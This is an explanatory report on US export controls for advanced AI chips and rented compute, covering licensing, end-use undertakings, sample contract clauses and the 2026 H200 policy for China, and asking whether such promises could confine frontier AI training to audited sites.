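# End-use undertakings for advanced chips and cloud compute, and whether they can confine frontier AI training to audited sites

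## Chips, cloud compute and the reach of export controls

An end-use undertaking is a promise about who will use a supplied item, where and how. It may come from the buyer, a supplier, a government or the operator of the site where the item ends up. Such promises now accompany many sales of advanced AI chips and are spreading to the rental of computing power ("compute") in data centers. The United States sets most of the terms because nearly all the leading AI chips depend on American designs, software or factory equipment, wherever they are made.

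The undertakings in force today mostly serve to keep compute away from particular countries, above all China. Using them to confine frontier training to audited sites is so far only a proposal. Frontier training means training AI models at or near the largest scale and highest capability of the time, and audited sites are data centers whose security, chip inventory, customers or workloads an outside party checks against a stated standard. Whether undertakings could confine frontier training in this way depends first on which items the US rules cover, at what points in a chip's life the rules apply, and how much a seller has to know before the rules bind it.

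The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods with military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) states that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows it to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction. The advanced AI chips that the EAR control, and the servers containing them (together, the "covered chips"), mostly carry the classifications 3A090 and 4A090.

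### From the designer to the tenant

An Nvidia chip in a Malaysian data center passes through several companies on its way there. Nvidia, the leading designer, owns no chip factory, so it sends its designs from California to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. For the most advanced chips, this is usually TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry prints the circuits on silicon wafers. Then either the foundry or a specialist packaging company, known as an OSAT ("outsourced semiconductor assembly and test"), cuts up the wafers, mounts each processor beside stacks of fast memory and tests the result. A server builder fits the chips into machines, commonly eight to a server, or 72 to a rack in Nvidia's larger systems. The servers go directly or through a distributor to a data center operator, which provides the building, electricity, cooling and network.

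Some operators run their own programs on the machines. Others rent the machines out, which the industry calls infrastructure as a service. A tenant on another continent can use them by remote access, sending software and data over a network and getting results back without any chip being moved. A cloud company may also act as an intermediary, renting capacity wholesale from an operator and letting it to customers with whom the operator has no direct dealings.

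Information about a chip's use sits at the far end of this chain, with the operator, who knows who its tenants are or can find out. The designer and the foundry know exactly what the chip is, but very little about who will run what on it in three years' time. Much of the regulation is meant to get information about use back to the seller and to extend obligations from the seller to the operator.

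The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also put duties on companies near the start of the supply chain. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip unless they can show otherwise. Without a check at this stage, a Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip might design its own and order it from a foundry abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), BIS has since narrowed the ways of overcoming the presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or its ultimate parent is based.

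### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines three events that can trigger the EAR. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country.

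In the Malaysian example, Nvidia exports technology when it sends the design to Taiwan, and the server builder reexports when it ships finished machines from Taiwan to Malaysia. If the Malaysian operator later sells the machines to someone else in the country, or puts them to a different use, that is an in-country transfer, even if the machines never move. The definition of in-country transfer matters most for end-use undertakings because it lets US rules apply to a chip after delivery. Without it, only the contract would enforce a promise about use.

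US export controls can apply to a chip made in Taiwan and shipped to Malaysia. The EAR cover everything inside the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and foreign-made goods with enough controlled American content. That generally means more than 25 percent by value, or more than 10 percent for the countries under the heaviest embargoes. For chips, the broadest provision is the foreign direct product rule. *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, from the legal news site Mondaq, explains that an article made wholly abroad, with no American parts, which never passes through the United States, still falls under US jurisdiction if it derives from American technology or software, or if the factory made it on equipment that does.

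The version for advanced computing has, in practice, two conditions. The item must be a direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, or come from a plant outside the United States that is, or has a major component that is, a direct product of listed US technology or software. It must also have one of the covered classifications. The rule formally includes a destination condition, but any location worldwide has satisfied it since January 2025. Morrison Foerster note that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026 when it removed most of the rule that had introduced it. BIS has applied this reasoning even to Chinese-designed chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating the EAR.

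The Bureau of Industry and Security states that an item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license. Some other provision has to impose that requirement, usually based on the destination, the user or the use. The United States already claims authority over nearly every covered chip in the world but requires a license for only some of their movements. To attach conditions to many more chips, it would have to extend the license requirement but not its jurisdiction. That would be legally easier than extending jurisdiction, though probably harder diplomatically.

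All three legal events involve a foreign country, so none occurs when a chip stays in the United States. Shipping a chip from a US warehouse to a US data center is not an export, and moving it to another domestic user is not an in-country transfer, because the EAR reserve that term for changes within a foreign country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) concludes that the newest rule does not by its terms cover compute rented from a facility in the United States. Any plan to confine frontier training to audited sites would therefore need another legal basis for those in the United States.

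Rental also raised a difficulty abroad, because a tenant who logs in from Shanghai to a machine in Malaysia receives no shipment. The law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how companies to which nobody could lawfully ship the chips were able to use them through rented capacity in third countries, including in Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips during these years. National Law Review attributes this largely to data centers built to serve Chinese customers, and partly to diversion (movement of chips to places or users without authorization). BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already covered such arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls its claims about these past deployments contestable.

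### Licenses, knowledge and Country Group D:5

A license is BIS's authorization for a particular export, reexport or other regulated activity. A license exception is a standing authorization in the regulations, which a company may use without applying if it meets the stated conditions. BIS announces in advance the policy it will use to review license applications. Applicants can expect a license under a presumption of approval and a refusal under a presumption of denial. Undertakings can make the most difference under case-by-case review, where the decision depends on the facts and on what the applicant is willing to promise.

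According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm guide, controls based on an item's classification apply regardless of what the exporter knew. Controls on end use generally apply only where the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines that word broadly, to cover certainty, near-certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about. BIS may infer such awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts. According to the law blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement, the wording targets willful blindness and has been in the EAR since 1996.

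In practice the test depends on "red flags", which the Bureau of Industry and Security describes in its guidance as abnormal circumstances suggesting an improper use, user or destination. An exporter who finds one must investigate it before shipping. Morgan Lewis lists several that the May 2025 guidance added for AI chips, including a customer that will not disclose where its parent company is headquartered, a data center that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run what it is buying, and a cloud provider that cannot affirm that its users are not Chinese companies. In July 2025 one exporter accepted a $140 million penalty in a settlement based on "reason to know", including awareness of a high probability. Morgan Lewis describes the settlement as the first of its kind.

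Liability also extends beyond the seller. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to finance, store, use, transport or service an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. The prohibition can cover a bank that lends against a shipment of servers or a tenant that uses them.

All this works tolerably well for facts that a diligent company can look up, which usually include a customer's ownership, shell companies aside. A rule about training would depend on what a tenant computes, which is much harder for a chip seller to discover.

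The countries of concern come from Country Group D:5 of the EAR, which lists countries under a US arms embargo. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations*, D:5 mirrors a State Department list, and additions to or removals from that list take effect in D:5 at once. By National Law Review's count, the group has 22 members, including China, Russia and Iran. China here includes Hong Kong, while the chip rules name Macau separately. Cambodia left the State Department's list in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) amended D:5 to match the following February.

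Since October 2023 the test has applied to companies as well as territory. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS extended its worldwide licensing requirement to chips for any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm is therefore treated as a restricted-country company. The list sorts buyers by nationality and by the state of American diplomacy. It is not based on whether a site is secure or a training run dangerous, so a careless developer in a friendly country passes easily.

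### Measuring compute

To say how powerful a chip is, the EAR use total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. The National Law Review gives 15,832. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter numbers. The H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but its score is the same.

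The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, so a rack of 72 B200s has about 2.6 million. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 despite its faster memory, because TPP does not count memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security set a separate limit on memory bandwidth when it revised the China policy in January 2026. TPP also measures only speed, while the size of a training run is speed multiplied by the time the chips run.

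Frontier training needs many chips because one would take far too long. Suppose a run requires 10^26 operations, a round figure for illustration that the largest runs of 2026 may well exceed. One H100 at full speed would need about 3,200 years. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume they average 40 percent of peak speed. To finish in 90 days, a developer would then need about 32,500 H100s, with an aggregate TPP of about 515 million, or around 14,000 B200s. The chips have to exchange intermediate results throughout the run, so developers link them with very fast networks and prefer to have them on one site or a few closely connected ones. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies above 12 million aggregate TPP, equivalent to 758 H100s according to National Law Review. Those chips would need more than ten years for this run on the same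 assumptions, so the threshold covers a great deal of computing that is nowhere near the frontier.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips and supercomputing in China on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also offered companies a model certificate for their due diligence. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the definition of a covered chip, adding, among other changes, a test of performance density so that buyers could not get around the limit with larger numbers of smaller chips. The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS presented it as a way to regulate the worldwide spread of the most advanced models and of large clusters of chips. The rule combined a global license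 requirement with country allocations and security standards for approved data centers. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The older controls on China stayed in place, according to Mondaq. On 15 January 2026, BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, under a list of conditions, for exports of the H200 and comparable chips from the United States to China and Macau. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it also took the new step of extending the controls from shipments of hardware to the remote supply of computing power.

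The term "artificial intelligence" hardly appears in the November rule. Since September 2026, US government documents have used "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead, under Executive Order 14434. Only the wording has changed, so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip of the kind described here.

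## What an end-use undertaking is and what gives it force

Before a server builder ships machines to the Malaysian data center in the earlier example, it may have the operator sign a page or two about what the machines are for. A full undertaking names the party making the promise and the party who can enforce it. It identifies the items, ideally by serial number, and lists the uses and transfers it prohibits. It also gives someone a right to inspect, and sets how long the promise lasts and what happens if the operator breaks it. Standard government forms leave out several of these parts.

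A signed undertaking has little force unless another party's decision depends on it, such as a government's decision to grant a license or a supplier's decision to keep delivering.

### End-user certificates and statements

The most familiar undertaking is the end-user certificate, a signed statement that the buyer gives to the exporter, who normally files it with a license application. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate export controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses, keeps a list of the assurances its members commonly request. The current version, *End-User Assurances Commonly Used* (2022), is not binding, and members choose which assurances to use. Britain uses the *End-user and Stockist undertaking form (EUU)*, last updated in June 2025. The American counterpart is the Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser, which the foreign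 buyer completes under rules set by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

| Part | Wassenaar list | UK undertaking | US consignee statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Description, with quantity or value | Description and quantity | Items in the exporter's license application |
| Use | Declared use only, where appropriate; no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles for them | Declared use only; same weapons exclusion | Use described by the buyer |
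| Transfer | Optional promises against re-export, relocation or transfer to another domestic user | No transfer for those weapons or in breach of an embargo | No resale or re-export to unapproved countries or contrary to the statement |
| Inspection | Optional | None | None |
| Duration | Optional | None stated | None stated, but the buyer must report changes |
| Breach | None stated | None stated | Fine, imprisonment or loss of export privileges for false statements |

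The right to inspect is very important for keeping an activity at particular sites, but it is only optional here. A compendium of best practices from the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) treats visits as voluntary on both sides and unenforceable, even where a buyer has agreed to them. On that view, a visit after shipment can only inform the next licensing decision.

Resale is another weak point. If an exporter sells to a firm that resells locally, the Wassenaar list treats the reseller as the end user, so a certificate for a shipment of AI servers could be complete without naming the company that will run them. The UK government's *End-user undertaking (EUU) form guidance* is stricter. A stockist with a confirmed order must have its customer sign a separate undertaking, and may sign for itself only when it has no buyer yet. But the British form was plainly designed for equipment used by its owner.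 It makes details of other people who will "use or access the items" optional, and in a rented data center those people are the tenants.

American rules deal more carefully with changes of plan. A company might truthfully state in March that it will train its own models, then decide in June to rent the machines out. A penalty for false statements would not be enough, because the statement was true when the company made it. So the signer also promises to send the exporter a replacement statement promptly if material facts or intentions change. After reading it, the exporter knows about the new use and makes any further shipments at its own risk.

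The eCFR's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser*, the government's online text of the regulation, requires the signer to know the facts personally, have authority to bind the company and control what happens to the items. A sales agent cannot sign. But BIS routinely requires the statement only for certain major military equipment and otherwise asks for it case by case, so an application to export AI chips does not automatically include one.

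Wassenaar guidance for military exports also separates negative assurances from positive ones. A buyer giving a negative assurance promises not to do something, such as re-export without consent. A positive assurance limits the buyer to a stated use, and for production technology the Wassenaar Arrangement suggests that governments could tie it to a location or a legal entity. Undertakings meant to keep chips from China are largely negative. A promise to train frontier models only at audited sites would be positive and tied to a place. This kind of assurance is less common but has a precedent.

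Differences between countries' rules weaken all these documents. The United Nations disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2023) reviewed past diversion cases and found that differing national requirements and a lack of shared definitions seriously hamper transfer controls. A chip that passes through Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia may acquire three sets of paperwork, each naming a different company as the "end user".

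### License conditions

A license can turn the buyer's description of its plans into a legal limit. Under BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the EAR on licensing, a license authorizes only the items, end uses and parties described in the application and its supporting letters. If the application says the Malaysian operator will serve local banks and the operator instead rents the machines to an AI developer, it has gone outside the license, even if BIS wrote no separate condition against doing so.

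Anything the applicant leaves out of a license application is forbidden, whereas a buyer under a contract of sale can usually do whatever the contract doesn't prohibit. BIS explains in its answers to exporters' questions that a license does not authorize resale, or access by nationals of an embargoed country, unless the applicant specifically asked for it.

Applicants can also bargain with BIS, which may ask them to accept conditions during its review. If BIS intends to refuse an application, it must tell the applicant what changes, if any, would make it reconsider, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. An exporter could use that time to get a stronger promise from its customer, for instance about inspections.

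Under the rule, as reproduced by the law library Chan Robles, the license holder must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them and, where the license requires it, obtain their written acknowledgment. The license holder remains responsible for every condition except those directed at someone else. If anyone made a false or misleading representation to obtain the license, the license is void from the day BIS issued it, so the holder loses its authorization even for shipments that have already left. BIS can also revoke any license without notice.

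These are strong terms, but they exist only where a sale needs a license, which a sale inside the United States does not.

### Contract terms

A supplier can put an undertaking into any contract of sale. In a template from ICPA (2009), an association of trade compliance professionals, the customer promises to obey the EAR and accepts that the promise continues after the business relationship ends. This matters for chips, which may run for years after the last invoice.

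Contracts can contain almost anything the parties agree on, including inspection rights and a ban on particular workloads, and they can bind customers in Texas as well as in Malaysia. But normally only the parties can enforce them. A supplier that discovers a breach has to choose between keeping a large customer and suing over a harm it may not have suffered itself. Damages compensate for loss, and Nvidia suffers no ordinary commercial loss when a customer trains a model the contract prohibits.

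Exporters also like to collect signed certifications to protect themselves. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns that recent enforcement actions show boilerplate clauses and self-certifications cannot outweigh other signs of a violation. Some Chinese customers may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them. The firm suggests the parties might instead promise to exchange accurate information, without endorsing either country's law, though it concedes this leaves the contract less certain.

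### Assurances between governments

When a company's own assurance is not enough and BIS would otherwise reject the application, the EAR provide for an assurance of suitable end use from the company's government. BIS has five days to send the request to the Secretary of State, who then has ten days to approach the other government. These steps do not count toward the 90-day limit for deciding a license. The Wassenaar compendium mentions diplomatic notes and formal declarations that exclude certain uses and guarantee the final user and location.

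China issues its own kind of certificate. BIS's *People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement* requires one for any computer that needs a license for China, whatever its value. The importer obtains the certificate from the Ministry of Commerce, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*.

The government of the importing country can send inspectors into a building and prosecute the owner, which a foreign supplier cannot do. That government's promise is worth most when it wants the undertaking kept. If it breaks its word, the exporting country will rarely have a court to go to and must respond through license refusals or diplomacy, at some cost to its own chip makers.

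### Bans, pledges and technical limits

A government can impose a ban or refuse a license without the buyer's agreement. By signing an undertaking, the buyer accepts duties that a ban alone would not impose, such as keeping records or admitting an auditor, usually in exchange for the chips.

That exchange is missing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The National Law Review describes a one-page text with four layers of oversight for frontier models. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee make sure problems are fixed. No agency supervises the companies, they face no penalty for ignoring the text, and it sets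 no standard for the auditors' qualifications or independence. None of the four layers concerns chip sales, although Nvidia signed.

A former negotiator of foreign-investment agreements is harsher about the Accord in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. In the Accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls. The writer says a government lawyer would strike out both words at once because nobody could prove such a statement false. The signatories use "will" only where they promise to meet regularly. The National Law Review sees more value in the Accord as a model for later legislation, and the Accord's text does allow for turning the steps into law. Both readings can be right, but for now a company could ignore the Accord without losing a license or a delivery of chips.

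A technical limit on a chip works without a promise from the buyer. After the October 2022 controls, Nvidia built the A800 for China with a chip-to-chip link that ran at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the A100. Every later owner of an A800 has the slower link, whatever the terms of sale. But the chip runs at the same speed for a weather forecaster as for a weapons laboratory. A limit of this kind applies equally at audited and unaudited sites, unless engineers build in a way to verify where the chip is or who is using it.

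### What follows a breach

The Export Control Reform Act, as Congress passed it in 2018, allows a fine of up to $1 million for each willful violation, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. The civil maximum is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. If 14,000 B200 chips, about enough for the illustrative training run described earlier, cost $35,000 each, the order is worth $490 million and the civil maximum is $980 million. Actual penalties can be much lower than the maximum, and a foreign company with no assets in the United States might not pay.

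BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, barring it from some or all US exports. BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) notes that the EAR prohibit others from exporting to a denied party. The Entity List is a separate list of foreign parties that exporters need a license to ship specified items to. BIS can add a company because of the risk it poses, without proving that it broke a promise. Exporters who then ship to it without the required license are liable even if they do so unknowingly.

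Suppliers can also terminate the contract, refuse the next order and stop providing repairs or software updates. Once a supplier knows that a violation has occurred, General Prohibition 10 may require it to stop servicing the item. But installed chips keep running. Cutting off supply hurts a developer that will need the next generation of hardware in two years, but would do much less to stop one that already has enough chips for the single run it cares about.

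### Who is liable after resale

Chips are often sold several times before anyone switches them on. Nvidia might sell to a distributor, which sells to a reseller in Singapore, which sells to the Malaysian operator. If the operator then passes the servers to a restricted-country company without the necessary license, the operator has made an unlawful transfer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server builder are not responsible for what happens after resale unless they had knowledge, in the EAR's broad sense, that the reseller intended to divert the chips.

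Foreign resellers are liable too because, as US agencies put it, "the law follows the goods". BIS can on its own impose civil penalties on a foreign company, but a criminal case needs an indictment from the Department of Justice and usually an extradition. Investigators also need company records, and perhaps access to a building, in a country whose government may not cooperate. There are only a few large distributors, according to Avellar and Grunewald, but the resellers are numerous, small and spread around the world.

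The contractual position is weaker. In this example the operator made its promise to the reseller, and Nvidia has a contract only with the distributor. The undertaking does not bind later buyers unless each contract has a flow-down clause, which obliges the buyer to obtain the same promise from the next buyer. Even then, unless the original supplier has a right to enforce the last promise in the chain, it will depend on a small reseller to sue its own customer.

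### Testing a clause

American officials have long drafted similar promises for foreign investments. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews these investments for risks to national security. It can let a risky deal go ahead if the parties accept a "mitigation agreement", whose terms must be reasonably calculated to be effective and allow for verification, monitoring and enforcement. The same test works for any undertaking, although CFIUS has no general power over chip exports.

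In a 2020 speech, an official of the Department of Justice, which sits on the committee, described how the department judges such promises. Officials look at the parties' incentives and ask whether the promise would solve the problem if kept. They want reporting duties, access to staff and documents, and often a third-party monitor. The department made about 35 site visits in 2019, some lasting several days. If officials do not trust a party, they block the deal instead of hoping to catch every violation. For this reason, the government recommended revoking China Telecom's US licenses in 2020, after concluding that the company had failed to comply with a 2007 agreement and that further terms would not reassure officials.

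GAO, Congress's audit office, found in 2024 that the number of CFIUS agreements had grown roughly fourfold in a decade. The penalties the Justice official cited were modest, at $1 million in 2018 and $750,000 in 2019. He attributed both cases to companies putting too few resources into compliance.

Consider a clause, invented here, for the proposed purpose of confining frontier training to audited sites:

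> The Operator believes that frontier training should take place in appropriately audited facilities and will cooperate with reasonable requests for information.

An operator could sign this and train anything anywhere. It has promised to hold a belief, so the clause is not effective. Nobody could verify compliance without knowing what "frontier training" and "appropriately audited" mean. No one in particular has the right to request information, which rules out monitoring, and nothing happens if the operator refuses. A repaired version might read:

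> 1. The Operator shall not use the Chips, or allow anyone else to use them, for a training run above the threshold in Schedule 1, except at a site with a current audit certificate under Schedule 2. Runs that contribute to the same model count as one.
> 2. The Operator shall record the serial number and location of every Chip, and the customer, number of Chips and running time of every job above the size in Schedule 1. It shall keep these records for five years.
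> 3. The Operator shall report to the Supplier and the Auditor every quarter, and within 72 hours of discovering a breach.
> 4. The Auditor may enter any site holding the Chips on 48 hours' notice and check them against the records.
> 5. The Operator shall not transfer the Chips until the recipient has accepted these terms in writing, in a form that the Supplier can enforce.
> 6. If the Operator breaches term 1 or refuses entry under term 4, the Supplier shall suspend deliveries and software support within ten days and notify the Agency.
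> 7. These terms apply as long as the Operator holds the Chips.

Term 1 now forbids a definite act, and its second sentence keeps the operator from splitting one large run into several small ones. The auditor can use the records in term 2 to verify compliance, provided there is some way to detect false entries. Terms 3 and 4 allow monitoring between audits. The word "shall" in term 6 is important for enforcement, because a supplier that can choose whether to suspend a profitable customer might never do so.

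The supplier could still ignore its own duty, and the operator would be unlikely to sue to have its deliveries stopped. The agency therefore needs a right to enforce the terms itself. For sales abroad that need a license, BIS could get that right by writing the terms into the license. Inside the United States, the agency would have to be a party to the contract, or Congress would have to give it the power.

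## Conditions attached to chip sales to China and the Gulf

In January 2026 BIS added a set of undertakings to its licensing policy for chips such as Nvidia's H200 sold to China and Macau. But six months later it named a short list of trusted buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that could have the chips without a license. Both policies specify in detail who may have the chips, but to confine frontier training they would also have to limit what the buyers train.

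### Which chips qualify for China

The January policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP well under the limit and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, the other example BIS gives, only just qualifies, because its peak speed of about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second gives it a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200 is far outside the limit. BIS also confined the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule.

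Even for chips within these limits, the Bureau of Industry and Security kept its presumption of denial for shipments from outside the United States and for shipments to Chinese companies' sites abroad. ByteDance, for example, therefore has a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Beijing than for the same chips in its own data center in Malaysia.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so before the chips can go to China, they have to enter the United States. A laboratory tests them there, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

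### The exporter's certifications

An exporter applying under this policy must supply nine certifications, or commit to supplying them before shipping. Otherwise, BIS will review the application with a presumption of denial. The exporter signs every certification, including those about what the Chinese buyer will do. The table combines the two certifications about the chip's performance.

| Subject | Whose promise | Evidence before export | What BIS could check afterward |
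|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Exporter | Specifications, any design changes, laboratory certificate | Chips from the same batch |
| Supply to US customers | Exporter | Data on stocks, orders and foundry capacity | Order books and delivery dates |
| 50 percent volume cap | Exporter | Shipments to the United States and to China | Sales and customs records |
| No military or weapons use, no barred parties | Exporter, on behalf of the buyer and its remote users | Exporter's confirmation | Ownership, contracts and customer files |
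| KYC | Exporter, relying on the buyer | Description of the buyer's procedures | Customer files and login records |
| Remote users | Exporter, relying on the buyer | List of intended users | The operator's accounts, compared with the list |
| Model weights and access to trained models | Buyer or its cloud customer, through the exporter | Exporter's verification, in no set form | Published models, contracts and network logs |
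| Physical security | Exporter, relying on the buyer | Description of the site's security | The site itself |

The strongest evidence concerns the chip's performance. The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there and hold no financial stake in any party to the sale. It may test a sample from each batch if it chooses the sample itself, and BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time. But the laboratory confirms only the technical specifications, so its certificate does not show how the chips are used once they reach China.

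The volume cap limits the aggregate TPP of each product exported to China and Macau to half of what American customers have received since the product went on sale. If American customers had received a million H200s, the limit would be 500,000. BIS can verify compliance from records inside the United States. The cap preserves an American lead in chip numbers, but it doesn't stop a Chinese buyer from using all its chips for one training run.

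BIS's explanation of the policy is stricter than the regulation on KYC and physical security. According to the explanation, the buyer "will employ rigorous" KYC procedures and has "demonstrated" sufficient security. The regulation requires only that the exporter obtain a description of the buyer's procedures and describe the security of its site. BIS can reject an application if the description is poor, but an exporter that accurately described weak security would have met the written requirement.

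The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No company on the Entity List may take part in the sale, and the buyer may not give any of the barred parties remote access. An operator can screen its customers' names against published lists, but this would miss a tenant with an ordinary commercial name and a military contract. To identify such a tenant, the operator would need to see its contracts or examine its work.

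The list of remote users covers anyone who is located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, that means nearly every customer. The exporter lists the users the buyer intends to serve, but the provision does not require an update when another customer signs up later.

BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but none of the nine certifications includes the buyer's consent to an inspection. BIS can ask Nvidia for records in California, but it would need the operator's cooperation, and probably Beijing's, to inspect a Chinese data center. It could still make inspection a condition of an individual license.

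### The promise about model weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other hardware without repeating the training, so a control that applies only to chips does not cover the weights, which are the most valuable thing the chips produce.

Under the January policy, the exporter must verify that the buyer, or a cloud customer, "will not transfer model weights trained on the AI commodities" to any end user the license does not disclose, or without BIS's authorization. The exporter must also verify that the company will not give military users or other barred parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. Otherwise, an army laboratory could use the finished model over the internet without obtaining the weights.

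The clause applies only if the buyer or end user rents out computing power, so it would not cover a developer that trained models solely for itself on its own machines. It would probably cover Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which all run cloud businesses.

The wording is also ambiguous. The regulation forbids a transfer to an end user "not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization from BIS". A strict reading requires both disclosure and authorization, but a looser one requires only one of them, which would let a company pass its weights to any customer named in the application.

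Many Chinese developers post their weights online for anyone to download, so no license could list everyone who receives them. Doing this without BIS's permission would seem to break the promise on either reading. BIS would easily notice the publication, but it would be difficult to prove that the developer trained the model on licensed H200s if it also owned older Nvidia chips or Huawei's. A private transfer would be harder to notice, because the weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

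The exporter has to verify what another company will do with a model that does not yet exist, but in practice it can get little more than a written promise from its customer.

The AI Diffusion Rule had controlled model weights more directly, by putting those of some advanced models on the control list. The November 2026 rule removed that control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The January clause instead makes a promise about weights a condition of chip sales. That promise applies to the model after training and does not limit the size or location of the training run.

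### Licenses and deliveries in 2026

These promises have hardly been tested in practice, because few H200s reached mainland China in the policy's first months. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip. In late February Nvidia confirmed a license for a small number, and in March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had licenses for several Chinese customers and was restarting production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026).

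By mid-May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, citing Reuters, reported that each company could buy up to 75,000 chips and that Nvidia had delivered none. In August the *Financial Times* put the limit at 100,000 per company.

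Beijing was by then the main obstacle. In January it had given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, but its National Development and Reform Commission still had to approve each purchase. In mid-July an American trade official told a congressional hearing that very few had shipped. In August, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had since received roughly 10,000 each. Their combined total is about 5 percent of the quantity Beijing had approved in January.

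Chinese regulators told the companies to keep most of the remaining chips in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. Tom's Hardware calculates that the 500,000 H200s Nvidia was reportedly holding, largely for Chinese customers, would draw about 625 megawatts. Hong Kong's 47 data centers have a total of about 581 megawatts.

Beijing's import rules only partly resemble the American system, though Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* argues that Beijing has copied it, with its own quantity caps and a condition on location. The American rule requires the chips to stop in the United States for testing, while Beijing's instruction determines where they end up. That instruction is the closest thing in this trade to a rule that ties chips to a place, and it appears intended to protect Chinese chip makers.

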